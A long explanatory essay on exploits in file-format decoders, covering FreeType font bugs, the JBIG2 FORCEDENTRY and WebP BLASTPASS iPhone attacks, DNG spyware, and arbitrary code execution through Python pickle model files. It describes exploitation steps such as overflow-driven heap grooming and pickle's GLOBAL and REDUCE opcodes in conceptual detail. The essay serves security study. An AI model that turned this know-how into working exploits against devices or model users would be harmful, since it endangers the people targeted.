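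Two flaws from June 2026 were in the TrueType bytecode interpreter. Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Project Zero discloses 4 bugs in FreeType* that Jurczyk found both, along with two in other parts of the library. One was in SHZ, an instruction that shifts a group of points. The interpreter miscalculated where to stop and could write out of bounds, which might have let an attacker run arbitrary code. The other was in IUP, the instruction involved in the Pwn2Own attack eleven years earlier. FreeType counted a character's outlines with a number that could not go above 32,767, so a character with more could cause an endless loop or an out-of-bounds read. When Project Zero published the details, the developers had fixed the source code but had not yet released a new version.

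Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found a flaw in FreeType's handling of Multiple Master charstrings that could let a font write outside the charstring's storage area. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MHV0A2SD · freetype2* (2026), the model found it by analysing the code, without making a font that triggered it. The security company Trail of Bits judged the finding genuine, and FreeType's developers patched the flaw in March 2026, a day after receiving the report. Multiple Masters, which few font designers had wanted, had now produced serious flaws in 2015, 2020 and 2026. Jurczyk had suggested in 2021 that Microsoft disable the feature.

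### A language model in a font

Firefox, Chrome and Android use HarfBuzz, a library that chooses and positions the shapes for a line of text. In 2023, while other developers were making font interpreters safer, HarfBuzz's developers added a more powerful one as an experimental option. It lets a font include its own code for choosing and positioning shapes. The code is in WebAssembly, a bytecode originally designed for web browsers.

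In 2024 Søren Fuglede Jørgensen used this option to make llama.ttf, a valid TrueType font that contains a language model and the inference engine to run it. The model is tiny, with 15 million parameters, and writes simple children's stories. Willison's *llama.ttf* describes Jørgensen typing "Once upon a time" and then dozens of exclamation marks, which turned into a continuation of the story. Hackaday's *llama.ttf is AI in a font* (2024) adds that the font also changes every "o" to "ø".

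The font exploits no bug. HarfBuzz limits a font's code to turning characters into shapes and placing them, and llama.ttf stays within that limit. The story exists only in how the computer draws the text, so anyone who copies it gets the original exclamation marks. A reader can therefore see text that differs from what the document stores. Few people are likely to encounter this by accident, because the font needs a copy of HarfBuzz built with WebAssembly support, as fuglede explains in *llama.ttf*.

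## JBIG2: a computer built from image operations

JBIG2 is a compression format for black-and-white images, mainly scanned pages. It has no scripting language or bytecode, so it seems much more passive than PDF or TrueType. In 2021, researchers found that NSO Group, a company that sells spyware to governments, had used a bug in Apple's JBIG2 decoder to build a small computer out of image operations. The researchers named this zero-click iPhone exploit FORCEDENTRY.

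### How JBIG2 shrinks a page

JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s, when storage and bandwidth were scarce. The JBIG Committee's *14492 FCD* (1999), the final draft of the standard, lists fax, document archives and web images among its uses. PDF has included JBIG2 since version 1.4, according to Artifex's *jbig2dec*, and many office scanners used it to make small PDFs.

A page of English repeats a few dozen shapes. A JBIG2 encoder stores one copy of each shape in a symbol dictionary, then records every position where the decoder should draw it. The encoder groups patches of pixels that look alike, without recognising letters. Beer and Groß (2021), two Project Zero researchers who analysed the attack, mention that bad grouping has changed figures in scanned invoices and measurements in construction drawings.

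To avoid such errors, JBIG2 lets a file also store the difference between the shared shape and the original, a technique it calls refinement. Suppose 1 is a black pixel and 0 a white one. The operation XOR gives 1 where two pixels differ and 0 where they match. If one row of the shared "e" is 0110 and the same row of the original is 0111, the difference is 0001. The decoder XORs 0110 with 0001 to recover the original row.

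The format has three similar operations. OR gives black if either pixel is black, AND gives black only if both are, and XNOR gives black if the two match. The JBIG Committee suggested using AND as a mask, to clear part of a page before drawing something else there.

A JBIG2 file consists of segments, which the decoder processes in order in a single pass. One segment might define a dictionary, and another might draw a region and combine it with the pixels already on the page.

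### A PDF named as a GIF

In March 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phone of a Saudi activist. The group later re-examined a backup of the phone and found 31 message attachments with names ending in ".gif", which the phone had received immediately before the infection (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, *FORCEDENTRY*, 2021). Twenty-seven were actually copies of one small Photoshop file, and the other four were PDFs containing JBIG2 data. The group sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later. The attack had been in use since at least February.

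The team had good evidence that NSO was responsible. The spyware left a half-deleted database record that the team had seen only with Pegasus. It also used a process name, "setframed", from a 2020 Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist. Citizen Lab had never published that name, so an imitator would have been unlikely to know it.

The attack reached the PDF decoder through a cosmetic feature. Apple wanted GIF animations in its Messages app to loop forever, so the app processed any incoming file named as a GIF before showing the message. The function it called used a library called ImageIO to decode the image and redraw it as a new GIF, although it appeared only to copy the file. ImageIO ignores a file's name and works out the format from the contents, which is called format sniffing, so a PDF named as a GIF went to the PDF decoder.

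Sniffing is convenient when a picture has the wrong extension, but here it let a stranger send a file to any of more than 20 decoders when the feature needed only one. Beer and Groß estimate that those decoders probably amount to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Melissa's infected ".rtf" files had exploited the same kind of mismatch between a file's extension and its contents.

The listing that Marczak and colleagues published also shows that the JBIG2 data was in the PDF's cross-reference table rather than in a picture on a page. The attackers had specified that the table be decompressed twice by ordinary methods and then decoded as JBIG2. There is no obvious legitimate reason to store a list of object positions as a black-and-white image, so a stricter PDF parser could have rejected the file at this point with little risk of rejecting real documents.

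### How the page lost its edges

Apple had taken its JBIG2 decoder from Xpdf, an open-source PDF viewer. When a region of text used several symbol dictionaries, the decoder added up their symbol counts, reserved memory for one pointer (a stored memory address) per symbol, and then copied the pointers in. It kept the total as a 32-bit number. The attackers' file made that total overflow to a small value, so the decoder reserved far too little memory.

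Copying all the pointers would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed the process. The attackers avoided this by arranging memory so that the first pointers past the end of the buffer overwrote the decoder's list of segments. The decoder looked up each dictionary in that list before copying from it. Once the overflow had replaced the entries with bitmaps, the decoder skipped them because they were not dictionaries, and the copying stopped. The bitmaps passed pointer authentication, an iPhone hardware check meant to catch forged pointers, because they were genuine objects.

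The decoder wrote the last three pointers over the record that describes the current page, including its width and height. The attackers could not choose these values, which were memory addresses, but they only needed the height to be large. Half of an address, read as a height, is between about one million and four billion. The decoder used the height to check whether a drawing command stayed on the page, so after the overflow it accepted commands for positions far beyond the page's real memory.

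The attackers had also placed this record shortly after the page's pixels in memory. They could therefore draw over it with four-byte images and set the page's dimensions to whatever they liked. After that, they could read or change any memory whose distance from the page they knew.

They did not know those distances in advance, because an iPhone arranges its memory unpredictably. The blend exploit had overcome this with the font format's arithmetic instructions, but JBIG2 has none.

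### An adder made of pixels

A black-and-white pixel is one bit of memory. If the page's bounds no longer limit which pixels an instruction can reach, an instruction to XOR two pixels can XOR two bits almost anywhere in the process's memory. Processors compute using circuits called logic gates, which perform operations such as XOR on bits.

Beer and Groß argue that the available gates are enough to build any digital circuit. XOR with 1 flips a bit, so applying it to the output of an AND gate makes a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Any digital circuit can be built from NAND gates alone.

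Addition needs only AND and XOR to begin with. The table shows what happens when a circuit adds two bits:

| First bit | Second bit | Carry (AND) | Sum (XOR) | Result in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The last row is one plus one, which is two, or 10 in binary. Adding longer numbers works like column addition at school, where each column may also receive a carry from the column to its right. A second AND and XOR add that carry, and an OR merges the two possible carries into one.

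In binary, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01. The right-hand column is 1 + 1, which gives 0 and carries 1. The next column is 1 + 0, which gives 1, and adding the carried 1 gives 0 and carries another 1. The answer is 100, or 4. This textbook design uses five operations per column, so adding two 64-bit numbers takes 320 operations.

A circuit can compare two numbers with the same operations. XNOR gives 1 for each pair of matching bits, and the numbers are equal if the AND of all those results is 1. A circuit can also choose between two outcomes without jumping to another instruction. It computes both, uses AND to set the unwanted one to zero, and uses OR to combine the two results.

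NSO's file used more than 70,000 of these segment commands. They formed a full 64-bit adder, a comparator, and registers, which are fixed places to hold intermediate results. The attackers used this machine to search memory and calculate the addresses they needed. The decoder reads the file only once, which helps explain the large number of commands. Without loops, the attackers had to write out a repeated step each time they needed it.

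Beer and Groß slightly overstate the format's power when they call it Turing-complete. The decoder runs through a fixed list of commands once and then stops, whereas a Turing machine can run for as long as a problem requires. A circuit can still compute any function of fixed-size inputs. That was enough for the attack, which used the drawing commands as the instruction set of a weird machine.

### What the format allowed and what the bug added

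JBIG2's designers included operations that act as logic gates. A valid file can XOR or AND one set of pixels with another, and someone with enough patience could make a valid image that adds two numbers in black and white dots. Nobody would gain anything from this, because every input comes from the file itself, and whoever makes the file could work out the answer beforehand and store the finished picture. The decoder would still only draw a page, as intended.

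The overflow let the gates read values that the attackers did not know, such as addresses on one particular phone, and write the results where they would affect the rest of the program. JBIG2 became a general computer only when its operations reached memory outside the page image. A TrueType font or a PDF script, by contrast, can compute while the software works exactly as its designers intended.

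It is harder to say how much LangSec's advice would have helped. Designers who apply the principle of minimal power usually look for loops, jumps and scripts, and few reviewers would have removed XOR on pixels as too powerful. A strict recogniser might not have caught the overflow either, because the JBIG Committee allowed a text region to refer to any number of symbol dictionaries, so a huge total was not obviously invalid. As with the Dolby decoder, the program failed on a quantity that the specification did not limit. A check on the size of the total, or a language that checks every memory access, would have stopped the attack at its first step.

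### Why BlastDoor did not contain it

Apple had built a defence against this kind of attack. BlastDoor, introduced with iOS 14 in 2020, is a separate process that parses incoming messages. Groß (2021) examined it several months before Citizen Lab found the attack. Apple had written most of BlastDoor in Swift, though some parsing still used older C and Objective-C code. Its sandbox allowed little except computation. The process could not send anything over the network, had almost no access to the file system, and could contact only five other services on the device.

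BlastDoor did not stop FORCEDENTRY, because the step that made GIFs loop ran in a different process, called IMTranscoderAgent. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed the exploit specifically to get round BlastDoor, which had probably blocked the company's previous iMessage attack.

IMTranscoderAgent also ran in a sandbox, but a looser one. Beer and Groß (2022) explain how the attackers escaped it. The computer made of pixels served only to make the phone load and evaluate an expression hidden in the file. Apple's programmers use such expressions to filter lists, for example to pick out the names that begin with "t". Before 2007, an expression could call only five built-in functions, such as sum and average. Apple then extended the language so that an expression could call almost any function in the system's libraries. This let the attackers write the rest of the attack as expressions,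 without running machine code of their own.

The first expression deleted the fake GIF to hide the evidence, then sent a second expression to CommCenter, a telephony process outside the sandbox. As a precaution, Apple disables any expression that arrives from another process until the receiving code marks it as safe. But the attackers wrapped theirs in an object from an Apple prototyping tool, and the code that loaded this object marked the expression as safe without checking it, then evaluated it. The second expression reported the phone's model and software version to a server and fetched the next stage of the attack.

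Beer and Groß stress that this escape involved no memory corruption. Pointer authentication had no effect on it, and memory tagging, a newer hardware defence that catches many out-of-bounds accesses, would have none either. They found it hard to tell the features from the vulnerabilities. They blame the amount of code that could be reached from inside the sandbox, and argue that there should be little enough of it to review by hand.

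BlastDoor would probably have blocked this particular escape, because CommCenter was not among the five services that Groß found BlastDoor could contact. But a company with NSO's resources might have found another way out.

### The fixes, and the decoder's other copies

Apple fixed the overflow on 13 September 2021 in iOS 14.8. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 14.8 and iPadOS 14.8* (2021) describes the fix only as "improved input validation". The same update fixed a deserialization flaw in the phone's telephony software that let a sandboxed process get around its restrictions. This appears to be the flaw used for the escape through CommCenter. Apple did not list it until May 2022.

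Further changes reduced what a similar bug could reach. In iOS 15.0, released a week after the first fix, Apple moved all GIF decoding for messages into BlastDoor. An October update for people who stayed on iOS 14 limited the formats that IMTranscoderAgent would decode. iOS 15.1 stopped expressions from creating or destroying objects, removing some of the capability Apple had added in 2007. Apple also closed the shortcut through the prototyping tool.

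Limiting the formats was arguably the most valuable of these changes, because it protected against bugs in decoders that nobody had examined yet. Moving the work into BlastDoor helped less than one might hope. Beer (2025) found in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* that a later NSO attack again used images with misleading extensions, and that the faulty decoder ran inside BlastDoor. According to Apple's *BlastDoor for Messages and IDS*, messages from strangers now go through a different copy of BlastDoor than messages from people the user knows.

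Apple repaired its JBIG2 decoder and made it harder to reach, but did not remove it. Programs that open PDFs still need one because JBIG2 images are common in old scans. The format also remains an international standard, and the United Nations telecommunications agency lists an edition from August 2018 (ITU, 2018).

Apple's fix did not protect other programs that used the same code. Debian's *CVE-2022-38171* identifies the FORCEDENTRY overflow in all versions before 4.04 of Xpdf, the source of Apple's decoder. NVD's *CVE-2022-38784* records a similar overflow, in a function of the same name, in Poppler, another open-source PDF library. Poppler still had it in version 22.08.0, about a year after Apple's fix and eight months after Project Zero published the faulty lines. The same mistake had three CVE numbers, which made it easier for a developer to patch one copy and overlook the others.

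Programmers have since written new decoders, including *hayro-jbig2* and *gobig2* (2026), which are both unfinished. *hayro-jbig2* is written in Rust, and its developers forbid code that bypasses the language's memory checks. *gobig2*, written in Go, checks every length, count and dimension from the file against a configurable limit before it reserves any memory. Both still perform XOR and AND on pixels, as the standard requires, but a command that tries to access pixels outside the page should produce an error.

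## WebP, video and audio: errors in decoders of plain content

Attackers have taken over decoders for image, audio and video formats, even though most of these formats offer them less to work with than JBIG2, whose pixel operations they could turn into logic gates. A file in most of these formats contains little except compressed content and the numbers needed to unpack it.

The best-documented case is WebP, which Google introduced in 2010 to make web images smaller. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (September 2023) reported that NSO Group, the company behind FORCEDENTRY, had again attacked an iPhone without any action by its owner, who worked for a civil society organisation based in Washington. The attack, also called BLASTPASS, worked on the then-latest version of iOS and relied on CVE-2023-4863, a flaw in the WebP decoder.

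### Short codes for common values

WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values longer ones. Suppose an image has four colours, A to D, and A is the most common. An encoder might use 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The eight pixels AABACAAD then take 13 bits, instead of 16 at two bits per pixel. No code is the beginning of another, so the decoder always knows where each one ends.

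The file stores only the codes' lengths, here 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the decoder works out the codes from those lengths by a fixed rule.

To save time, decoders look up several bits at once in a table. If the table covers two bits, A fills two rows, because its code is 0 and the next bit can be anything. C and D have longer codes, so they share a row that points to a second, smaller table. The two tables have six rows in all, and no valid set of codes for four colours needs more. A programmer might therefore reserve memory for exactly six rows.

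But a file could also state that all four codes are three bits long:

| Next two bits | Lengths 1, 2, 3, 3 (valid) | Lengths 3, 3, 3, 3 (invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | Second table: A or B |
| 01 | A | Second table: C or D |
| 10 | B | Unused |
| 11 | Second table: C or D | Unused |
| Entries needed | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 |

These lengths are invalid because no code begins with 1, so half the table has no meaning. They also need two more entries than the programmer reserved. A decoder that checks for gaps only after filling in the table will write out of bounds before it finds the error.

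### A check that came too late

Google's WebP library, libwebp, contained the same mistake on a larger scale. Its main table covers eight bits, but codes can be up to 15 bits long. Google's developers calculated the largest table that any valid set of codes could need. For an alphabet of 40 symbols, that is 410 entries. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* describes a search through every valid set for that alphabet, which found none that needed more. The calculation was right, but libwebp built the table before checking whether the codes were valid.

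The flaw was still difficult to trigger. The library put five tables one after another in a single region of memory, and most invalid codes would not reach the end of that region. Isosceles reached it by making the first four tables valid and as large as possible, then supplying invalid codes for the fifth.

Google's fix runs the table-building function once without writing anything, so the library rejects invalid codes before they can do harm. Isosceles first thought the fix worked by reserving more memory, and said it seemed to work "almost by accident".

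LangSec's central advice, to finish checking an input before acting on it, would have prevented this flaw. The flaw supports the theory more clearly than the Dolby and JBIG2 overflows do, because their specifications set no limit for such a check to enforce.

### How one number was enough

The flaw gave NSO very little control. Each table entry holds a symbol and a small count of bits. The fifth table's symbols run from 0 to 39, and the attackers wrote an entry with symbol 39 and a bit count of 7. Beer thinks they had hardly any choice about these values. The entry landed 88 bytes past the end of a 12,288-byte block (0x58 and 0x3000 in hexadecimal). The decoder then detected the invalid codes and stopped processing the image, so the attackers could not use the rest of it to continue the attack.

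WebP can apply reversible transformations to pixels, somewhat as JBIG2 can, so Beer had expected another weird machine. Beer wrote a parser to see how the attackers had used the transformations and found that they had not used any. The compressed picture took up only 1,052 bytes, nearly all of them Huffman tables.

The whole file was 5.5 megabytes. Almost all of it was in a single metadata field called MakerNote, where camera manufacturers can store whatever they like. Apple's software reads this field as a property list, a general format for nested lists and dictionaries. Reading this one made the phone reserve memory nearly half a million times, for a total of almost a gigabyte. The attackers used it to control which pieces of data ended up next to each other:

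1. The property list arranged memory so that the Huffman tables came just before some of the memory allocator's own records. These records measure memory in blocks of 512 bytes.
2. The out-of-bounds write changed the recorded size of one item from 3 blocks to 39.
3. That item was the decoder's list of code lengths. When the decoder rejected the image, it released the list, and the allocator marked 39 blocks as free although other data still occupied most of them.
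4. The phone opened a second image, a TIFF, and copied some of its metadata into the supposedly free blocks. This overwrote part of a pointer that belonged to the property list.
5. The changed pointer led to a fake object, also supplied in the property list. When the phone discarded the object, it called a function that the attackers had chosen.

The attack thus used the decoder's reaction to the bad image. The need for a second image also explains why NSO sent a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the kind of file that holds a boarding card. Apple's messaging software accepts WebP images directly, but a pass can contain several images, which the phone opens one after another.

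The pass was missing several required files, so Apple's ordinary functions for displaying passes rejected it. The preview code inside BlastDoor, the sandbox for incoming messages, displayed it anyway.

### What expressive formats add

FORCEDENTRY needed its computer made of pixels to find addresses in the phone's memory. The BLASTPASS attackers already knew the addresses and wrote them into the pass before sending it. Beer suspects they obtained them through a separate flaw involving HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices.

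This weakens the claim that expressive formats are the main danger. A format with almost no computing power can still lead to a complete takeover if its decoder has a memory error and the attackers can learn the memory addresses some other way. The attackers also used more powerful formats, which designers would have missed if they had judged only WebP's own features. The property list gave the attackers fine control over memory, and a later stage of the attack used the same Apple expression language as FORCEDENTRY.

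An expressive file format can still save attackers a lot of work, as an attack on Samsung phones shows. Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded six malicious images to VirusTotal whose file names suggested they had arrived over WhatsApp. The images were in DNG, a format for raw camera data. A DNG file can include a list of operations for the viewing software to carry out, such as correcting lens distortion.

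Google Project Zero (2025) found that one of these operations, which adds a number to pixels in a chosen colour layer, didn't check that the layer existed. The image had three layers, but the attackers' file specified layer 5,125. They used this flaw to change the image's recorded dimensions, which let other operations reach memory outside the picture. With one of those, which replaces each pixel value with another from a lookup table, they copied addresses out of memory and converted them into the addresses they needed. Their tables covered seven versions of Samsung's library. The file contained thousands of operations, far more than the handful in an ordinary DNG.

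A single image could therefore exploit one flaw to run a command on the phone. The command unpacked spyware from a ZIP archive at the end of the image file. Unit 42, which named the spyware LANDFALL, found signs that it could record calls and track locations, and identified possible targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco. Samsung received a private report of the flaw in September 2024 and fixed it in April 2025.

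It is unclear whether victims had to do anything. Unit 42 thinks a zero-click attack was possible. Google Project Zero thinks a victim probably had to tap the image, because WhatsApp is not meant to download pictures from strangers automatically.

### One library in many programs

Writing a fast decoder for a complicated format takes skill and time, so most developers use an existing one. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's ImageIO all used libwebp, so a flaw in it affected all of them.

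Apple reported the flaw to the WebP project on 6 September 2023 and fixed its own products the next day. Chrome's update followed on 12 September. Mozilla's record of the Firefox fix, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, begins with a quotation from Chrome's announcement, which suggests that Mozilla learned of the flaw when the public did.

Many less visible programs also needed the fix. Miggo, a security company, lists affected packages for .NET, Go and Python, including Pillow, a popular Python image library. Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars, applied the same patch. A developer who installs a general image package may not know that it contains libwebp, so may not realise that a warning about WebP applies.

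Apple and Google gave the same flaw different CVE numbers, which added to the confusion. It later received a third, which NVD lists as a withdrawn duplicate.

Beer later obtained crash records indicating that someone was still trying to exploit the flaw in November 2023, two months after Apple's fix. Attackers can keep using a known flaw as long as enough people run old software, and when the flaw is in a shared library, they can look for those people among the users of many different programs.

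### What fuzzing missed

Google's OSS-Fuzz service had tested libwebp for years, including the lossless decoder that contained the flaw. Its fuzzers change files at random and keep the ones that make the program run new code, but they had already run the relevant code many times. To trigger the flaw, a fuzzer would have had to produce four valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by one table invalid in a particular way. One wrong bit would make the decoder stop safely, and the fuzzer would have no sign that it had come close.

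After the attack became known, Google released a new fuzzer just for the Huffman code. Isosceles ran it for a while, but it did not find the flaw either. Isosceles suspects that whoever discovered the flaw did so by reading the code and asking why nothing checked the size of the table.

AI systems can now do some of that reading. In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 flaws found by its AI agent Big Sleep, including some in the image library ImageMagick and in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play audio and video.

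In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264 video. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary videos have few slices per frame, but the decoder accepted files with enough slices for one to be numbered 65,535. It would then treat an empty entry as part of the picture and write outside its allocated memory.

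Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the error. As with WebP, the faulty code was easy to run, but only an unusual combination of values triggered the error. Anthropic thought this error would be hard to turn into a working attack.

Finding more flaws also makes more work for the people who fix them. In late 2025, FFmpeg's developers, many of them volunteers, complained about a report from Google's AI of a flaw in the decoder for video from a 1995 Star Wars game. Few people need to play that video, but a program that includes every FFmpeg decoder may try to open such a file if a stranger sends one.

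### From Stagefright to the attacks of 2025

Phones made such decoders much easier for attackers to reach. In July 2015 Joshua Drake, of the security company Zimperium, announced several flaws in Stagefright, Android's media library. Many phones processed video messages as soon as they arrived, so an attacker needed only the victim's phone number. Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable.

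One of the flaws was in the code for subtitles in MP4 videos. Stagefright added the size of a new block of subtitles to the size of those already read, and reserved that much memory. A very large size made the sum overflow, so Stagefright reserved too little. Drake had demonstrated the danger without attacking anyone. Google began issuing monthly security updates the next month, and in 2016 Android 7 split its media software into several restricted processes.

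Ten years later, attackers were still exploiting similar mistakes. In August 2025 Apple fixed a flaw in its own DNG decoder, CVE-2025-43300, after reports of attacks. Quarkslab compared the code before and after the fix. A DNG file can contain a compressed JPEG, and both the outer file and the JPEG state how many values make up each pixel, so one quantity is stated twice, as in the "2aaa" problem. An attacker could set the number to two in the outer file and one in the JPEG. Apple's decoder used both numbers without checking that they agreed, and wrote past the end of its allocated memory.

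According to Unit 42, attackers built a zero-click attack by combining this flaw with one in WhatsApp that could make a phone fetch and process a file from any web address.

Earlier that year, Apple had fixed CVE-2025-31200, a flaw in its audio software that attackers had exploited. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab wrote in a September 2026 post, collected by Intruder, that the exploit appeared to be NSO's work. Readers would need Citizen Lab's full evidence to judge this.

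The Dolby decoder on Google's Pixel phones is the best guide to how much work such an attack takes, because the researchers who built one recorded their time. Project Zero spent three weeks preparing, less than two days finding the flaw, and about eight weeks of one person's work exploiting it. The exploit had to guess one hexadecimal digit of an address, so each attempt had a 1 in 16 chance of working. But the decoder restarted about three seconds after each crash, so the attacker could send the message again.

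Hardly any real messages needed this decoder, because Dolby's formats are mainly for films and television, and Android phones don't come with software to record in them. Project Zero recommended that phones stop using rare decoders on incoming messages, which would also protect against undiscovered flaws.

### Sandboxes and memory-safe decoders

Sandboxes limited these attacks, but seldom as much as their designers intended. The decoder on Google's Pixel 9 lacked a filter that should have restricted its requests to the operating system, although several other Android devices had it. Project Zero estimated that the filter would have added at least a month to the work of developing the attack.

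The team later adapted the attack to the Pixel 10, which lacked the driver the attack had used to escape the sandbox. They found a replacement in two hours (Google Project Zero, 2026). A new video driver let programs map the hardware's control registers into their own memory but did not limit the size of the mapping, so a program could ask for a larger region that included the kernel's memory. Five lines of code were enough to read and change the kernel's memory. Google fixed the driver 71 days after the report.

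Samsung's decoder ran inside a service that scanned the owner's pictures to support AI features. An attacker who took over the decoder could read all the phone's photos and videos without having to break out of that service.

BLASTPASS's code ran inside BlastDoor, a strong sandbox. The attackers encrypted the next stage and sent the key in a later message. Beer has not been able to decrypt this stage, but thinks it probably contained the sandbox escape. A sandbox is useful if it forces attackers to find and conceal another exploit but, as Beer points out, it doesn't reduce the amount of code that a stranger can reach.

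Turning off risky features reduces the risk of attack. Apple confirmed to Citizen Lab that Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, blocked BLASTPASS. Most people leave it off because it also disables features they use.

A memory-safe decoder would have stopped BLASTPASS at the out-of-bounds write, before the exploit changed the allocator's records. But GCVE (2023) lists one Rust package among those affected by the WebP flaw. The package was vulnerable because it passed its images to the C library.

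A decoder written in Rust can still contain code that bypasses the language's checks. In 2025 Google's developers found an error in such code in CrabbyAVIF, Android's Rust decoder for AVIF images, and fixed it before releasing the affected version. The error could have caused an out-of-bounds write, though Android's memory allocator would have turned an attack into a crash. That November, Google described it as the first potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust code. Google estimated that its older C and C++ code had roughly 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines. These figures cover all of Android, not just decoders, and the Rust code differs from the C and C++ code in age and purpose, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

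## Pickle: a model format made of instructions

Pickle, Python's format for saved objects, stores instructions that can call almost any Python function when a program loads the file. An attacker can therefore use a pickle file to attack the program without relying on a programming error, which was necessary to take over a WebP or JBIG2 decoder. AI developers have shared models in this format for years.

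### Rebuilding an object

The instructions, or opcodes, run on a stack machine like the one that draws letters from a font's charstrings. It works through them in order until it reaches one named STOP. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* traces the machine as it rebuilds a harmless list of three items: the number 1, the text "2", and a dictionary that stores the number 4 under the key 3. Without some bookkeeping, the steps are:

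| Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | empty list |
| MARK | Adds a marker | empty list, marker |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 1 | empty list, marker, 1 |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "2" | empty list, marker, 1, "2" |
| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | empty list, marker, 1, "2", {} |
| BININT1, twice | Adds the numbers 3 and 4 | empty list, marker, 1, "2", {}, 3, 4 |
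| SETITEM | Stores 4 under the key 3 | empty list, marker, 1, "2", {3: 4} |
| APPENDS | Moves everything above the marker into the list | the finished list |
| STOP | Returns the object on top | nothing |

The bookkeeping includes copying objects into a numbered store called the memo, so that later instructions can reuse an object without building it again.

This list needs only types built into the machine. Programmers also define their own types, called classes. For an object of such a class, a pickle contains the class's name and the object's data but not the class's code, so the machine must be able to find the class and run whatever function rebuilds its objects. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI library whose arrays come with a function that reads weights from a file. The machine calls that function when someone loads a pickled model.

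### Two instructions are enough

*Sour Pickles* (Marco Slaviero, 2011) explains how this works and why it is dangerous. The GLOBAL instruction reads the names of a Python module and an object inside it from the file, then puts the object on the stack. This works even if the program that opened the file has not used the module before. The REDUCE instruction takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

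Whoever writes the file chooses the function and the arguments. Python's standard library includes functions that run operating system commands, and the machine does not distinguish them from the functions that rebuild arrays. An attacker can therefore execute arbitrary code without finding a bug. An attacker can also add instructions to someone else's pickle without changing the original object, so the victim may still get a working model. Trail of Bits altered a model built with PyTorch, the most widely used library for building AI models, so that loading it sent the files in the current folder to a remote server.

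Pickle can compute little on its own. Slaviero notes that it has no instructions for branching or comparing values, and Trail of Bits adds that it has no loops or arithmetic. A TrueType font can do all of these things. Pickle also keeps its instructions separate from its working data, so a pickle program cannot rewrite itself. But pickle can call Python, which has everything that pickle lacks. LangSec's principle of minimal power is still good advice here, as long as the designer counts the power of everything the format can call.

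Trail of Bits uses the idea of weird machines to explain how such a limited language can be unsafe, which seems unnecessary. A program that loads a malicious pickle can stay in what Dullien calls its sane states throughout, because the designers intended it to call the function named in the file. Pickle is closer to an Office macro than to FORCEDENTRY, except that Office eventually prompted the user before running a macro.

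Python's documentation carried a prominent warning against loading pickles from untrusted sources, but Slaviero had met developers who didn't know about the problem or didn't believe that anyone could alter their stored files.

### Why researchers used it anyway

Nelson Elhage published an attack on a pickle-based system and once thought the format had almost no good uses. More than a decade after the attack, his Made of Bugs post *What's with ML software and pickles?* describes how several years of working in machine learning partly changed his view.

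The argument starts from the purpose of research code, which is to answer a question. Researchers try many ideas, expect most to fail, and throw away most of the code. Suppose a researcher is testing a new kind of model. She has to send it to a cluster of machines for training, save its progress in case the hardware fails, and load it again later for experiments. With pickle, she can save the whole model object in one step, including any unusual components she has just added. With a stricter format, she would first have to decide how to describe each component, then revise the description whenever she changed the component.

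Another drawback of pickle is that old files often stop loading when the code changes. This matters less to someone who will never reopen most of them. The security risk is also lower when the same few people write and load every file. Elhage calls this use "basically fine", if somewhat distasteful, as long as it stays inside a trusted group.

Researchers who used pickle every day began using it for everything, and PyTorch made it part of the default format for saving models. Elhage points out that most PyTorch files need only lists, dictionaries, text and arrays, so people who downloaded a finished model took on all of pickle's risk but benefited little from its flexibility. Elhage's defence is convincing for laboratory use, but it doesn't justify publishing models with pickle, and Elhage doesn't claim it does.

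In 2021 Trail of Bits urged PyTorch's maintainers to adopt a safer format. The maintainers replied that they would consider more warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. That advice was little help to most users, because judging whether a pickle is safe means reading its instructions, just as judging a macro means reading its code.

### How common pickle models are

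Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained a pickle model, and 21% had models only in that format. Repositories with at least one pickle file received over 2.1 billion downloads that month, up from about 500 million two years earlier.

The larger figure overstates how often people load pickles. Most of those repositories also offered the model in safetensors, a format meant to hold only data, and many users will have loaded that version. Repositories that offered only pickle files still received more than 400 million downloads a month.

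Newer models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3%. The two studies identified pickle files differently, and the earlier one included old repositories, so the figures don't measure a fall from 45% to 9%. They do suggest that most of the remaining exposure comes from older models. But large organisations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, still use pickle, and the most popular recent pickle model had 7.2 million downloads a month. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings.

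### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face with code to steal passwords, collect details about the victim's computer, or open a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands. Most of the recent cases look small.

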